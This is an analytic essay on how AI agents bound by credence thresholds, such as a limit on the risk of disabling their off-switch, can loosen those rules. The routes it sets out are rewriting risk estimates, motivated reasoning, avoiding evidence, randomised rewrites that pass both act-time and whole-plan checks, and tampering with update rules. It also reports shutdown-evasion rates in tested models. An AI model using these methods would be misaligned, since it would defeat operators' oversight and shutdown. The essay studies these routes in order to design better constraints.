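# Incentives for AI agents to distort their own beliefs to loosen constraints

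## Constraints that depend on what an agent believes

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. Developers restrict agents with rules. Some rules concern the world directly, such as a ban on writing to a certain directory. Others depend on the agent's own estimates, and an agent that can influence those estimates may be able to loosen these rules without breaking them.

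Suppose an agent manages a company's servers and may restart one only if it thinks the chance of disabling its own off-switch is at most 1 percent. The off-switch is a program on one of the company's machines that passes the operators' stop command to the agent. One server has become slow. From the logs, the agent estimates a 3 percent chance that restarting it would disable the off-switch, so the rule forbids the restart. The agent could ask an operator, or it could look up which machine hosts the off-switch. If the inventory lists a different machine, the agent has a good reason to lower its estimate below 1 percent. But the estimate could also fall for a bad reason, or for no reason. The restart would then comply with the rule even though the danger to the off-switch had not changed.

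A *credence* is the probability an agent assigns to a claim, as used in its decisions. The definition mentions decisions because a software agent might write "3 percent" in its notes and act on some other number. The company's rule is a *credence threshold*, which forbids an act when the agent's credence that the act causes a named bad event exceeds a limit ε. The bad event here is *interference*, an act by the agent that improperly changes whether humans shut it down. The definition says "improperly" because an agent also makes its own shutdown less likely by doing good work, and nobody objects to that.

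*Belief distortion* is any change to a credence that the agent's evidence does not support. It differs from bad *calibration*, which is a mismatch between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated agent gives events a 10 percent chance, about one in ten of them happens. Calibration is a property of a set of estimates, so an agent could lower one estimate from 3 percent to 0.9 percent without much changing its record over a thousand restarts.

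### The shutdown problem

The off-switch comes from research on corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and they list four minimum requirements. The agent must tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the breakage. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new agents, so any agent it builds must also be corrigible.

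The difficulty is that an agent with almost any goal achieves more of it by staying switched on. The *shutdown problem* is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, has no incentive to prevent or cause the press, builds only agents that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursues its ordinary goal. An obvious idea is to reward the agent for shutting down after a press. Soares and colleagues show why this is delicate in a model with three steps: the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Let c be the reward for shutting down and v the value the agent gets if it tricks the programmers and then carries on. The trick costs χ and raises the chance of no press by δ, from a starting chance q. It pays whenever

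δ(v − c) > qχ.

If v = 100, c = 0, and a trick that costs 5 raises the agent's chance of staying on from 70 to 90 percent, the left side is 20 and the right side is 3.5, so the agent cheats. Raising c removes the incentive to cheat, but if c is too high, the agent gains by getting its own shutdown button pressed.

They are not satisfied with penalties for deception either. They argue that a penalty gives the agent a reason to look for ways of influencing its programmers that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover, and they would prefer a system that never looks for them. The same worry applies to credence thresholds, which an agent may be able to get around by distorting its own beliefs.

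Researchers disagree about how strongly real systems resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the usual arguments need large extra assumptions about what else an agent values, and that the experimental evidence is thin. He discusses a test by Schlatter and colleagues in which the three most capable of thirteen models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) evaded a shutdown script in 88 to 95 percent of runs. A plain instruction to comply reduced the rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in three leading models. Thorstad's doubts seem fair when applied to catastrophe, but they matter less for a credence threshold, because the server agent only needs to prefer the restart and needs no preference for survival.

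### Why absolute duties turn into thresholds

The rule could simply forbid interference instead of including the 1 percent figure. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes something close to this, which is to train AI systems with absolute constraints, including duties not to interfere with the shutdown button and to comply with it. The agent may still prefer that nobody presses the button, but the duties outrank that preference.

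Philosophers call this ranking *lexical priority*, meaning that one consideration always outranks another, however much of the other is at stake. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letters of two words matter only if their first letters are the same. One can score each act with two numbers. The first is −1 if the act violates the duty and 0 if it does not, and the second is the act's ordinary value. The act with the higher first number ranks higher, and the second numbers matter only if the first are equal.

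That works for an agent that knows whether its act would violate the duty. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) considers three possible policies for an agent that is unsure, and finds fault with each.

Almost every act has some chance of violating the constraint, so an agent that refused all such acts would have no permitted option. Writing a log entry might fill the disk that the off-switch needs, and even waiting might let the slow server fail and disable the off-switch. Maximising the expected value of the two-number score has much the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that such an agent must minimise the probability of a violation, whatever else it must give up.

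A ban only on acts that are certain to violate a duty would hardly ever apply, because almost nothing is certain. An agent 99 percent sure that a restart would disable its off-switch could go ahead if the benefit were large enough. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, also rules out a ban on acts that *in fact* violate the duty, since an agent that doesn't know whether an act violates it cannot use the ban to decide.

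The remaining option is a limit somewhere between 0 and 1, which has two well-known faults. The first is arbitrariness. Tarsney asks why an act would be fine at a credence of 0.27 but strictly forbidden at 0.28. He offers a partial answer from *stochastic dominance*, the principle that one should not pick an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. In the simplest cases, this principle forbids an act once the credence in a violation reaches one half. Tarsney grants that one half looks far too lax for serious duties, and it would be absurd for an off-switch.

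Engineers could tolerate an arbitrary threshold, which I think is no worse than an arbitrary speed limit, if it didn't create a sharp cutoff. An agent at 1.1 percent needs to lower its estimate by only a tenth of a percentage point to be permitted to act. A change that small is very hard for anyone to notice, yet it determines whether the agent can gain the whole value of the forbidden act.

The other fault appears when risks add up. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine two skiers who are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. Under his moral theory, he must kill deliberate attackers in defence of others but must never kill someone who poses a threat innocently. He does not know whether either skier is innocent. Suppose the limit on the probability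 of killing an innocent person is 1 percent, and each skier has an independent 0.8 percent chance of being innocent. Each shot is within the limit, but shooting both is forbidden because the chance that at least one skier is innocent is about 1.6 percent.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, answer that such a duty rests on what each individual may object to, so the limit applies to the risk each person bears, and neither skier bears more than 0.8 percent. Huemer replies with the case of a soldier under a 10 percent limit. The soldier may not shoot one man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being a non-combatant, but he may let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy its million inhabitants, since each of them ran a risk of only 10 percent. Huemer also notes that the original problem returns when several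 acts endanger the same person. This second objection seems decisive for the server agent, because its acts all endanger one off-switch and the same few operators.

So a designer has to choose what the limit applies to. An *act-time check* applies the threshold to each act separately, using the agent's credences when it acts. A *whole-plan check* applies the threshold now, using present credences, to everything a plan will lead to, including later acts. A hundred restarts, each with an independent 0.8 percent chance of disabling the off-switch, all pass the act-time check, but together they have a 55 percent chance of disabling it at least once, so the plan fails the whole-plan check. The whole-plan check can also be absurdly strict. Huemer's example is a court that convicts only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the limit. Over millions of trials, even that court is sure to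 fail the check. Barrington suggests a compromise in which the agent's tolerance shrinks as it uses up risk. The choice between the two checks matters more if a plan can include changing the agent's own credences, because an act-time check uses only the credences the agent has after the change.

### The rule as a formula

Let A be the set of available acts, V(a) the value the agent expects from act a, and P(interference | a) its credence that interference follows if it does a. The rule is:

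choose the a in A with the highest V(a), among those with P(interference | a) ≤ ε.

Here are some made-up numbers for the slow server.

| Act | V(a) | P(interference given a) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0.01% |
| Ask an operator first | 6 | 0.1% |
| Restart now | 10 | 3% |

With ε at 1 percent the agent asks an operator. With ε at 5 percent it restarts, and the threshold makes no difference to anything. A *binding case* is one in which the threshold changes what the agent may do, and only the 1 percent limit makes this case binding. (If no act at all passes, the formula has no answer, and the designers need a default such as waiting.)

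If the figure in the last row were 0.9 percent instead of 3 and ε stayed at 1 percent, the agent would restart. The designers set ε, and the environment determines which acts are available, but P is a state of the agent. In an agent built on a language model, P is stored partly in the trained weights and partly in the notes and reasoning that the agent writes before it acts, and the agent works with those notes and reasoning constantly. The set of permitted acts therefore depends on something that the agent may be able to change.

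More refined versions of the rule also depend on what the agent believes. Barrington would have the agent calculate the expected weight of a violation and round it to the nearest multiple of n. If a violation has weight 1 and n is 0.02, every risk below 1 percent rounds to zero, which is the same as the company's threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another approach, which gives a violation a large finite penalty and caps the value of everything else. With a cap of 100 and a penalty of 1,000, an agent may run a risk of up to 10 percent for a big enough benefit. This replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual tradeoff, but the agent still multiplies the penalty by its own credence.

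A more promising repair is to define the limit by what the evidence supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what a person ought to do given her beliefs from what she ought to do given her evidence, and the two can differ when her credences do not fit the evidence. Huemer takes his probabilities to be relative to evidence, and Aboodi, Borer and Enoch write of "(justified) certainty", while Tarsney states the threshold in terms of credence. The distinction matters for judging people, because someone who has talked himself down to an estimate of 0.9 percent has kept the belief-based rule but broken the evidence-based one. The evidence-based rule helps less when an agent applies it to itself, because the agent's view of what the evidence supports is also its own estimate. An outside auditor with access to the same evidence is better placed to apply it.

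The formula gives the agent no reason to protect P from corruption. An agent that can change its own beliefs or rules has *reflective stability* if, by its current standards, it would choose not to corrupt them. Whether an agent under a credence threshold has this property depends mainly on which check applies and what the agent expects to gain.

### Four routes to a looser constraint

The crudest way for an agent to loosen such a constraint is to rewrite the belief it depends on. The agent edits the file that stores its risk estimate, or retrains the part of itself that produces the estimate, changing it from 3 percent to 0.9 percent. Barrington observes that when designers plant a false belief in a system, the falsehood spreads to every belief correlated with it. An agent that stops believing the off-switch is on this server has to believe that it is somewhere else, and will then misjudge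 the other machines. These side effects are presumably small when the agent's estimate starts at 1.1 percent.

*Motivated reasoning* is reasoning steered towards a conclusion because the reasoner wants it to be true. The agent can do this without editing anything. It lists reasons why the off-switch probably runs on another machine, revises its estimate after each, and stops when the estimate drops below 1 percent. Every reason may be sound, but the agent looked only for reasons that favoured the conclusion it wanted and stopped once it had enough of them. This can happen without any plan to deceive.

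*Selective inquiry* is choosing which evidence to seek or avoid by its effect on what one will be permitted to do, while updating correctly on whatever is seen. In a variant of the example, the agent starts at 0.8 percent and may already restart the server. Opening the inventory would take a second. The file would most likely show that the off-switch is elsewhere, and the agent would restart the server as planned. But the file might name this server, and then the restart would no longer be allowed. An agent that cares only about the restart can only lose by reading the file, so it doesn't read it. The agent has not distorted its beliefs and may be perfectly calibrated, in that about eight of every thousand restarts it rates at 0.8 percent disable the off-switch. A simple check of stated probabilities against outcomes would find nothing wrong, although the agent could have avoided all eight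 by reading a file.

The last route is to leave a known error uncorrected. An agent might take its estimates from a script and have learned last week that the script overlooks off-switch programs on older machines. It has not fixed the script, which still returns 0.5 percent. Given the evidence, the agent's credence should now be higher, but the agent has not updated it. A rule against tampering with one's beliefs would not cover this case, since the agent has not changed them.

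An agent can use all four routes under many other rules. "Act only if you believe the operator authorised it" is a credence threshold in which the bad event is acting without authority, and an agent that wants to act gains from reading an old message generously. The same is true of a security-testing agent that may attack only machines it believes are within the scope of the test, or an agent that may release records only to people it believes have a right to them. Tarsney gives a similar human example of a man who has tickets to a big game this afternoon but vaguely remembers promising to help a friend paint her house. Authorisation is often easier to check in practice than interference, because a message or signed form can let someone else see afterwards what the agent had grounds to believe.

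## When changing its own beliefs pays for a constrained agent

Of the four ways to loosen a constraint, rewriting a belief is the easiest to quantify. In an example with illustrative figures, a server agent has to repair a failing cluster, which is a group of servers that work together. The limit ε is 0.01. Act A restarts the whole cluster and is worth 100 to the agent. The agent's credence that A would disable the off-switch is 0.05, because there is a 5 percent chance that the off-switch program runs on this cluster. Act B moves the work to spare machines. It is worth 60, and the agent's credence that B would interfere with the off-switch is 0.001. The agent can also open the file that stores its credence about A and change 0.05 to 0.01, at a loss of 1 in time and effort.

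If the agent doesn't change its beliefs, the threshold forbids A, and the agent does B, which is worth 60. This is a binding case, and A is worth 40 more than B.

### One check at a time

An act-time check alone permits the rewrite, because editing the file does not disable the off-switch. After the edit, the agent's credence that A would disable the off-switch is 0.01, which is within the limit, so the check also permits A. The agent gets 100 − 1 = 99 instead of 60. Each action met the limit under the agent's credences at the time, but the evidence still supports a 5 percent risk to the off-switch, five times the limit.

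The agent can plan this and open the file knowing that the new figure is wrong. The plan depends on the agent using that figure later, when it decides whether to restart the cluster.

A whole-plan check blocks the agent from rewriting its beliefs, because the rewrite leads to A, which has a risk of 0.05 under the credences the agent held before the change.

The check works only if the agent predicts that it will do A after changing the file. The agent could try to corrupt this prediction first, by making itself believe that it would stick with B. But it can foresee that this earlier edit also leads to A, so the check forbids that edit too. The check likewise forbids the first step of any plan that the agent knows will end in A. It doesn't help if the agent never had such a plan, as when it merely avoids a piece of evidence.

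### What gets through both checks

Designers could apply both checks at every step. That stops a rewrite that is sure to work, but it can let through one that will probably fail.

Suppose the rewrite succeeds with probability 0.15. Perhaps another program usually restores the file, or perhaps the agent is likely to remember the edit and correct itself. If the rewrite succeeds, the agent does A, and if it fails, the agent does B. By the agent's present credences, the total risk is

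0.15 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.001 = 0.00835,

which is under the limit. The expected value is

0.15 × 100 + 0.85 × 60 − 1 = 65,

which is more than the 60 from B. So the rewrite passes the whole-plan check and pays. If it succeeds, A then passes both checks, because the agent judges A with the false credence.

| Chance that the rewrite succeeds | Expected value | Total risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 59.8 | 0.20% | Permitted, but B alone is worth more |
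| 5% | 61 | 0.35% | Permitted, and pays |
| 15% | 65 | 0.84% | Permitted, and pays |
| 25% | 69 | 1.33% | Forbidden |
| 100% | 99 | 5% | Forbidden |

The rewrite is both permitted and worthwhile if its chance of success is between 2.5 and about 18.4 percent. Because the two checks forbid only the more reliable rewrites, an agent with a reliable method could gain by making it fail at random. The random draw would have to happen inside the rewrite, though. If the agent rolled a die first and started a reliable rewrite only on the right number, the whole-plan check would apply again after the roll and forbid the rewrite, because the risk would by then be 5 percent.

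The agent could apparently get the same benefit without distorting its beliefs by choosing at random, doing A with probability 0.15 and B otherwise. The total risk is again 0.00835, and the value is 66 because no value is lost to a rewrite. Mixing a risky act with a safe one is a standard solution to problems of this kind. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) cites a proof that, under standard assumptions and with a single constraint, some optimal policy randomises in at most one situation, between two acts.

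But this agent can't always act on the coin toss. When the coin lands on A, the agent still has a credence of 0.05 that A causes interference, so the checks forbid A and the agent does B. It gets 60 however the coin lands. A successful rewrite of its beliefs is different because it removes the credence that would have stopped the agent.

The agent could also build a machine that tosses the coin and then carries out A or B by itself. Starting the machine would be a single act with a risk of 0.00835, so it would pass both checks. A rewrite works in much the same way, with the agent's later self in place of the machine.

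Repeated attempts can push the total risk past the limit even when each one passes the checks. A failed rewrite leaves the agent where it was, except for the loss of 1. It can then consider one more attempt followed by B, which again carries a risk of 0.835 percent and passes the checks. Over five attempts judged one at a time, the chance that one succeeds is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56 percent. The total risk is about 2.8 percent, nearly three times the limit, and the series is worth about 78.5 to the agent. Two attempts already carry a risk of 1.46 percent, so if the agent expects to try again after a failure, the whole-plan check rules out the first attempt.

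The blocked coin toss and the repeated attempts both arise because the agent applies the same limit afresh at every step. Planners with honest beliefs have this problem too. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) works through an example by Haviv in which a gambler has a 10 percent chance of winning a lottery and wants to keep his chance of bankruptcy no higher than 30 percent.

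| | Squander | Save |
|---|---|---|
| After a win | worth 50, bankruptcy certain | worth 30, bankruptcy 0.05 |
| After a loss | worth 20, bankruptcy 0.4 | worth 10, bankruptcy 0.2 |

Before the draw, his best plan is to squander after a win and save after a loss. His total chance of bankruptcy is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which is within the 0.3 limit. But if he wins and applies the limit again, he can't squander, because he would be certain to go bankrupt, so he has to abandon a plan he had good reason to adopt.

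Chow and Pavone's remedy is to carry the limit forward. After each step, the new limit equals the old limit, plus the risk in the rest of the plan, minus the risk that the plan carried before the step. (Their own solution has the gambler save in both cases, which is worth 12. Their formula also allows the better plan, worth 14, because the limit after a win becomes 0.3 + 1 − 0.28 = 1.02.)

Under this rule, if the server agent's coin lands on A, the limit rises to 0.01 + 0.05 − 0.00835 = 0.05165, and the agent may restart the cluster. The coin toss is then worth 66, compared with 65 for the unreliable rewrite, so the agent has no reason to corrupt its beliefs. The rule also prevents repeated attempts, because after one failed rewrite the limit falls to 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00835 = 0.00265, which is less than the 0.00835 another attempt would need.

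Operators may not like an agent knowingly taking a 5 percent risk with its off-switch, but the average risk over many such cases stays below 1 percent, as they asked. The weak point is probably the running limit, because the agent might edit that number too.

### What a false belief costs elsewhere

A rewrite pays when the value gained from the looser rule exceeds the cost of the rewrite plus the losses in other decisions that use the false credence. Let s be the chance that the rewrite succeeds and C its cost, which the agent pays either way. Let L be the losses that a successful rewrite causes in other decisions. The rewrite pays if

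s × (V(A) − V(B)) > C + s × L.

If the only check is at act time, the agent benefits from a reliable rewrite when L is below 39, and from the 15 percent rewrite when L is below about 33.

To see where L comes from, suppose the off-switch program also schedules the company's backups. Before routine maintenance on the cluster, the agent can give up 2 to copy the schedule. Without a copy, it will lose 100 if the program is there. At a credence of 0.05, the copy saves 5 on average, so it is worth making. After the rewrite, the agent expects the copy to save only 1 and skips it. Judged by the honest credence of 0.05, each skipped copy loses the agent 3 on average, so thirteen skipped copies would cancel the gain of 39.

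A false credence does no harm when the agent would have made the same decision anyway. If the copy cost 6, the agent would skip it at either credence, and if it cost 0.5, the agent would buy it at either. The agent goes wrong only when the right choice changes at some credence between 0.01 and 0.05. Smaller distortions are harder to notice, and they also do less harm. If the honest credence is 0.011, very few decisions are affected, and none can lose more than a thousandth of what is at stake.

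Barrington points out that a planted falsehood spreads to related beliefs, which is a reason to expect larger losses. In his example, designers fear that an AI system will replace humanity with "super-beneficiaries", imagined beings who turn resources into wellbeing much more efficiently than people do. So they teach it that some group of humans is more valuable than any number of these beings, a claim he assumes is false.

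If designers try to protect humanity by planting the false belief that humans are worth more than other creatures with exactly the same experiences, the system may find evidence against the belief and drop it. The designers can prevent this by setting the system's credence so high that evidence hardly moves it, but the system will then reason from the falsehood. It may conclude that humans are worth more because of their DNA, and then it might replace them with a great many creatures that have human DNA and feel nothing.

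An agent that deceives itself faces both problems, but usually in a milder form. Evidence from logs and inventories will push its credence back towards 5 percent, but the agent needs the false figure only until it has restarted the cluster. The false figure also distorts the agent's other beliefs only as far as the agent works out its implications. This would do a lot of harm to an agent that keeps all its beliefs consistent, but little to one in which a single routine reads the risk file and the others get their information elsewhere. The agent could even write a script that restores the true figure a minute later.

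A version of this problem arises in philosophical theories that tell people to treat very small probabilities as zero. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that ignoring a possibility changes the expected value of every act it bears on, so the agent will refuse any bet on that possibility. Barrington also argues that ignoring the possibility for only some acts can't give sensible answers for every act. A self-deceiving agent has an easier task because it needs the convenient answer for only one act.

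The size of the gain also depends on what the agent could achieve honestly. Suppose it could pay 1 to look up where the off-switch runs and get a certain answer. In 95 percent of cases the cluster would be clear and the agent could do A. Otherwise it would do B. This is worth

0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 60 − 1 = 97,

with almost no risk to the off-switch. A reliable rewrite beats the lookup by only 2, so even small losses elsewhere would make honesty more profitable. The unreliable rewrite, at 65, is far behind. The temptation is strongest when the agent can't find out the truth cheaply before it acts, and designers can remove much of it by keeping a good inventory.

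### A credence that only the constraint uses

Some designs keep the risk estimate separate from the agent's other beliefs. One of Barrington's proposals is to train two modules, a maximiser that suggests acts and a vetoer that refuses any act with too high a risk of violating a duty. The maximiser can affect the world only through the vetoer. If the vetoer has its own credence about interference, no decision about backups depends on that credence. L is then zero, so the agent gains by corrupting the credence whenever C is less than 40.

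Barrington expects the maximiser to learn which acts the vetoer will refuse and to stop valuing them. That is plausible, but the same training could teach it to describe acts so that the vetoer's estimate is low.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) finds the same effect in agents that learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, which a program called the reward function computes from what it observes. In one example, an agent moves around a grid and earns reward for the diamonds it appears to have brought to a goal area. It can add fake diamonds to the view, which the paper compares to taping small pictures over a camera lens. The net incentive to tamper is stronger when the reward function has its own view than when it shares the agent's, because faking a shared view also deprives the agent of information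 it may need. Similarly, a constrained agent has a stronger incentive to distort a credence that only the constraint uses than one it also relies on for its own choices.

Separation has the advantage that designers can lock the estimate away from the agent and so raise C. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation or encryption will keep working indefinitely as agents become more capable. A separate estimate with a weak lock looks like the worst arrangement, because the agent can corrupt it easily and without side effects. If the agent needs the credence for its own work, that gives some protection even when the lock fails, but only as much as the agent stands to lose by getting that work wrong.

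### Tampering with a belief or with the rule that updates it

An agent that changes 0.05 to 0.01 in a file still learns from evidence as before. It could instead change how it learns, so that no evidence ever raises the figure above 0.01. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) separates these two kinds of tampering using causal diagrams, in which each circle stands for a part of the agent or its surroundings and each arrow shows that one part influences another. *Wireheading* means an agent corrupts its own workings to get the highest reward without doing its task.

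The analysis starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that has unlimited computing power and can affect the world but not its own parts. It then allows the agent's actions to affect six of those parts: the reward signal, the reward function, the observation, the function that produces observations, the belief, and the function that updates beliefs. The agent has a reason to tamper with a part only if that part influences the reward. It gains from faking what it sees if the reward depends on observations, but not if the reward depends directly on the state of the world. If the reward depends on beliefs, the agent may have a reason to corrupt both the belief and the update function.

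Their example is a cleaning robot. If it loses reward when it sees dirt, it can avoid the loss by closing its eyes. If it loses reward when it *believes* there is dirt, closing its eyes doesn't help, because that gives it no evidence that the dirt is gone. But it could overwrite the stored belief in its memory with whichever belief earns the most reward. Or it could replace its update function with one that treats every observation as evidence of a clean room.

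Majha and colleagues simulated four of the six kinds of tampering. They used AIXIjs, a program that runs approximations of AIXI, on grids from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20. Each grid has one blue tile that triggers the tampering when the agent steps on it. They ran an existing version in which the tile corrupts the reward signal, and built new versions for the reward function, the observation and the observation function. In each version the agent chose to tamper, although agents with too little computing power sometimes missed the opportunity. They did not simulate tampering with a belief or with the update function, for which they offer only the argument about the robot.

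They also leave open whether exact Bayesian updating, the rule of probability theory for revising credences in light of evidence, would remove the incentive. Their robot could follow the rule perfectly and still edit the memory where it keeps the result, even though the rule fixes what the belief should be.

The robot's reward depends on the belief itself, so it chooses the most rewarding belief available. The server agent only needs permission to restart the cluster, so it has no reason to push the figure below 0.01. Its distortion will therefore tend to be smaller than the robot's, and probably harder to detect.

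How often the threshold binds determines whether the agent is better off changing the belief or the update rule. Changing the belief is enough for a single restart. An agent that faces the same threshold every day would save effort by changing the rule, but the new rule would distort every belief it produces, so L would be larger.

A changed rule is also worse for the operators. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), a position paper, lists the update rule among the parts that a self-modifying agent can alter, along with the range of hypotheses it considers and the layer that decides which self-edits to accept. The paper argues that human feedback works only while the agent can still learn from it. If the server agent has changed its rule for taking in reports, an operator's report that its estimate is too low may have no effect.

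### Agents that want to comply

An agent has no motive to distort its credences if it cares about complying with its constraints and judges compliance by the credences it has now. It would see distorting them as a way of getting itself to do something forbidden. Similarly, a person who sincerely wants not to drive drunk has no reason to tamper with his breathalyser.

This is a good objection to any claim that *all* constrained agents are tempted. It agrees with a formal result by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises it, self-modification is harmless when an agent evaluates possible futures with its current utility function.

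The same point holds in the example. Suppose the agent subtracts a penalty W whenever a plan ends in an act that is forbidden under its present credences. The reliable rewrite is then worth 99 − W, which is less than 60 if W is above 39. The 15 percent rewrite is worth 65 − 0.15W, which is less than 60 if W is above about 33. A strong enough desire to comply therefore also blocks the unreliable rewrite that passes both checks.

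But the objection doesn't describe an agent that merely obeys a credence threshold, because such an agent need not value compliance. Barrington accepts something like this for his absolutist systems, which he expects to look for loopholes in their duties. He answers that designers must specify the duties precisely and instill them properly through training. Precise wording does little to stop an agent from rewriting its own beliefs, because the duty stays the same while the agent's belief about the act changes.

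An agent may also have the different aim of *passing the check*. Suppose trainers reward finished repairs and punish any restart that the agent makes at a reported credence above 0.01. The agent can escape punishment either by avoiding the risk or by lowering its reported credence, but it finishes more repairs if it lowers the credence. This training could produce an agent that cares a great deal about compliance, as judged by whatever credence it holds when it acts, and such an agent has a motive to distort its beliefs.

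Developers of language-model agents do not write the agent's values as a formula, so they would have to find out from its behaviour which of these descriptions fits. Even an agent that sincerely wants to comply could leave an inventory unread or an error uncorrected, since neither requires planning a violation.

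## How a constraint loosens without deliberate self-deception

An agent can update its credences exactly as its evidence requires, never edit a file, and still be better off not knowing where its off-switch runs. A well-known theorem seems to rule this out.

### Why free information normally can't hurt

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected value never loses, on average, by looking at free evidence before it chooses. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and its history. Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone betting on a horse can work out its chances from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and many others. Ayer asked why the better-informed probability should guide the bet, since both are correct relative to their evidence. Good answered that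 acting on the better-informed one has an expected value at least as high. Frank Ramsey had already proved much the same thing in a note he never published, and Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

The proof is short. For each act j and each possible test result k, let f(j, k) be the chance of result k multiplied by the expected value of act j given that result. An agent that doesn't look has to choose one act for all results, so the most it can expect is

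max over j of Σₖ f(j, k).

An agent that looks can choose the best act for each result, and expects

Σₖ of max over j of f(j, k).

This can't be smaller, because the informed agent could always ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway.

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes an agent that can either perform one of a list of acts now, or learn the answer to a question and then perform one of the same acts. If a credence threshold determines which acts are permitted, learning the answer can rule some out, including the one the agent would otherwise have performed.

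Take the failing cluster again, with a restart (A) worth 100, moving the work to spare machines (B) worth 60, and ε at 0.01. This time the agent's credence that A would disable the off-switch is 0.008, so the threshold permits A. A free scan would raise that credence to 0.05 with probability 0.15, and otherwise lower it to about 0.0006. (The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 0.008, as correct updating requires.) The values of f are:

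| | Scan finds nothing (85%) | Scan raises an alarm (15%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| B | 51 | 9 | 60 |

Without the threshold, the agent would do A whether or not the alarm sounded, so the scan would neither help nor harm it. With the threshold, an alarm forces the agent to do B, and its expected value with the scan is 85 + 9 = 94. It would therefore give up as much as 6 in expected value to avoid the scan. The operators would surely want the scan, since it cuts the risk to the off-switch from 0.8 percent to about 0.065 percent, even counting the small risk from B.

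Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020), in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, give a geometric explanation of why information can't hurt an unconstrained agent. If the best value the agent can expect is plotted against its credence, the curve between any two points lies on or below the straight line joining them. (They plot losses, which turns the picture upside down.) Evidence replaces one credence with a spread of credences that has the same average, so the agent's expected value stays the same or rises. A threshold adds a sudden drop to the curve. In the example, the value drops from 100 to 60 at a credence of 0.01, so an agent with a credence just below 0.01 loses on average when evidence moves its credence up or down at random.

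Good's argument also covers evidence that an agent already has. He suggested treating that evidence as a record and each lookup in it as another free observation, so by his theorem the agent should look. That advice can also fail under a threshold, and an agent may then be worse off for rereading its own notes. If a note records that the agent's risk script misses older machines, the agent has the same reason to leave the note unread as it has to skip the scan.

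### An old dispute about limits on risk

Operations researchers met this problem in the 1970s, in *chance-constrained programming*, which looks for the best plan among those that meet a requirement with at least a stated probability. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, constructed an example in which information has negative value, and perfect information is worse than a sample. *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* complained that he only sketched the philosophical objections he drew from it. A decade later Jagannathan proposed giving the planner a utility function, so that information no longer has negative value. LaValle (1987), in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, replied that this solves a different problem, so Blau's example still holds.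 Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)*, reviewed the exchange and used a numerical example to show how hard it is to make sense of the value of information while keeping the constraint.

LaValle's reply seems right. In the cluster example, if a penalty of 4,000 for disabling the off-switch replaces the limit, the agent still switches from A to B at a credence of 0.01. Ignoring B's small risk, the two options are then equally good, because A is worth 100 − 4,000 × 0.01 = 60. At a credence of 0.008, A is worth 68 and the agent expects 92 with the scan, so it would give up as much as 24 to have the scan. Under the limit, it would have given up 6 to avoid it. But the operators no longer have a limit on the risk. If A were worth 200, the same agent would restart the cluster at any credence up to 3.5 percent.

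The problem also arises in practice. Pozzi and colleagues study regulations that require an owner to repair a structure when its probability of failure is too high. An owner who would rather take the risk may refuse a free inspection, or even pay to prevent one. Pozzi and colleagues also cite an environmental clean-up project whose managers took few field samples, to reduce the chance that the samples would contradict a computer model that predicted success. They add that the law usually punishes recklessness (knowingly exposing others to a risk) more heavily than negligence, which gives people a reason to avoid learning about risks. *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints* (Li and Pozzi, 2021) extends the analysis to sequences of decisions, which an agent also faces in its work.

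### Choosing a test for the answer it permits

An agent just above the limit has the opposite incentive. Suppose its credence is 0.0101, and a test would move it to 0.0100 or 0.0102 with equal probability. The agent would learn almost nothing about the off-switch, but the test is still worth 20 because half the time it would let the agent choose A, which is worth 40 more than B. This is the "overvaluation" in the titles of both papers.

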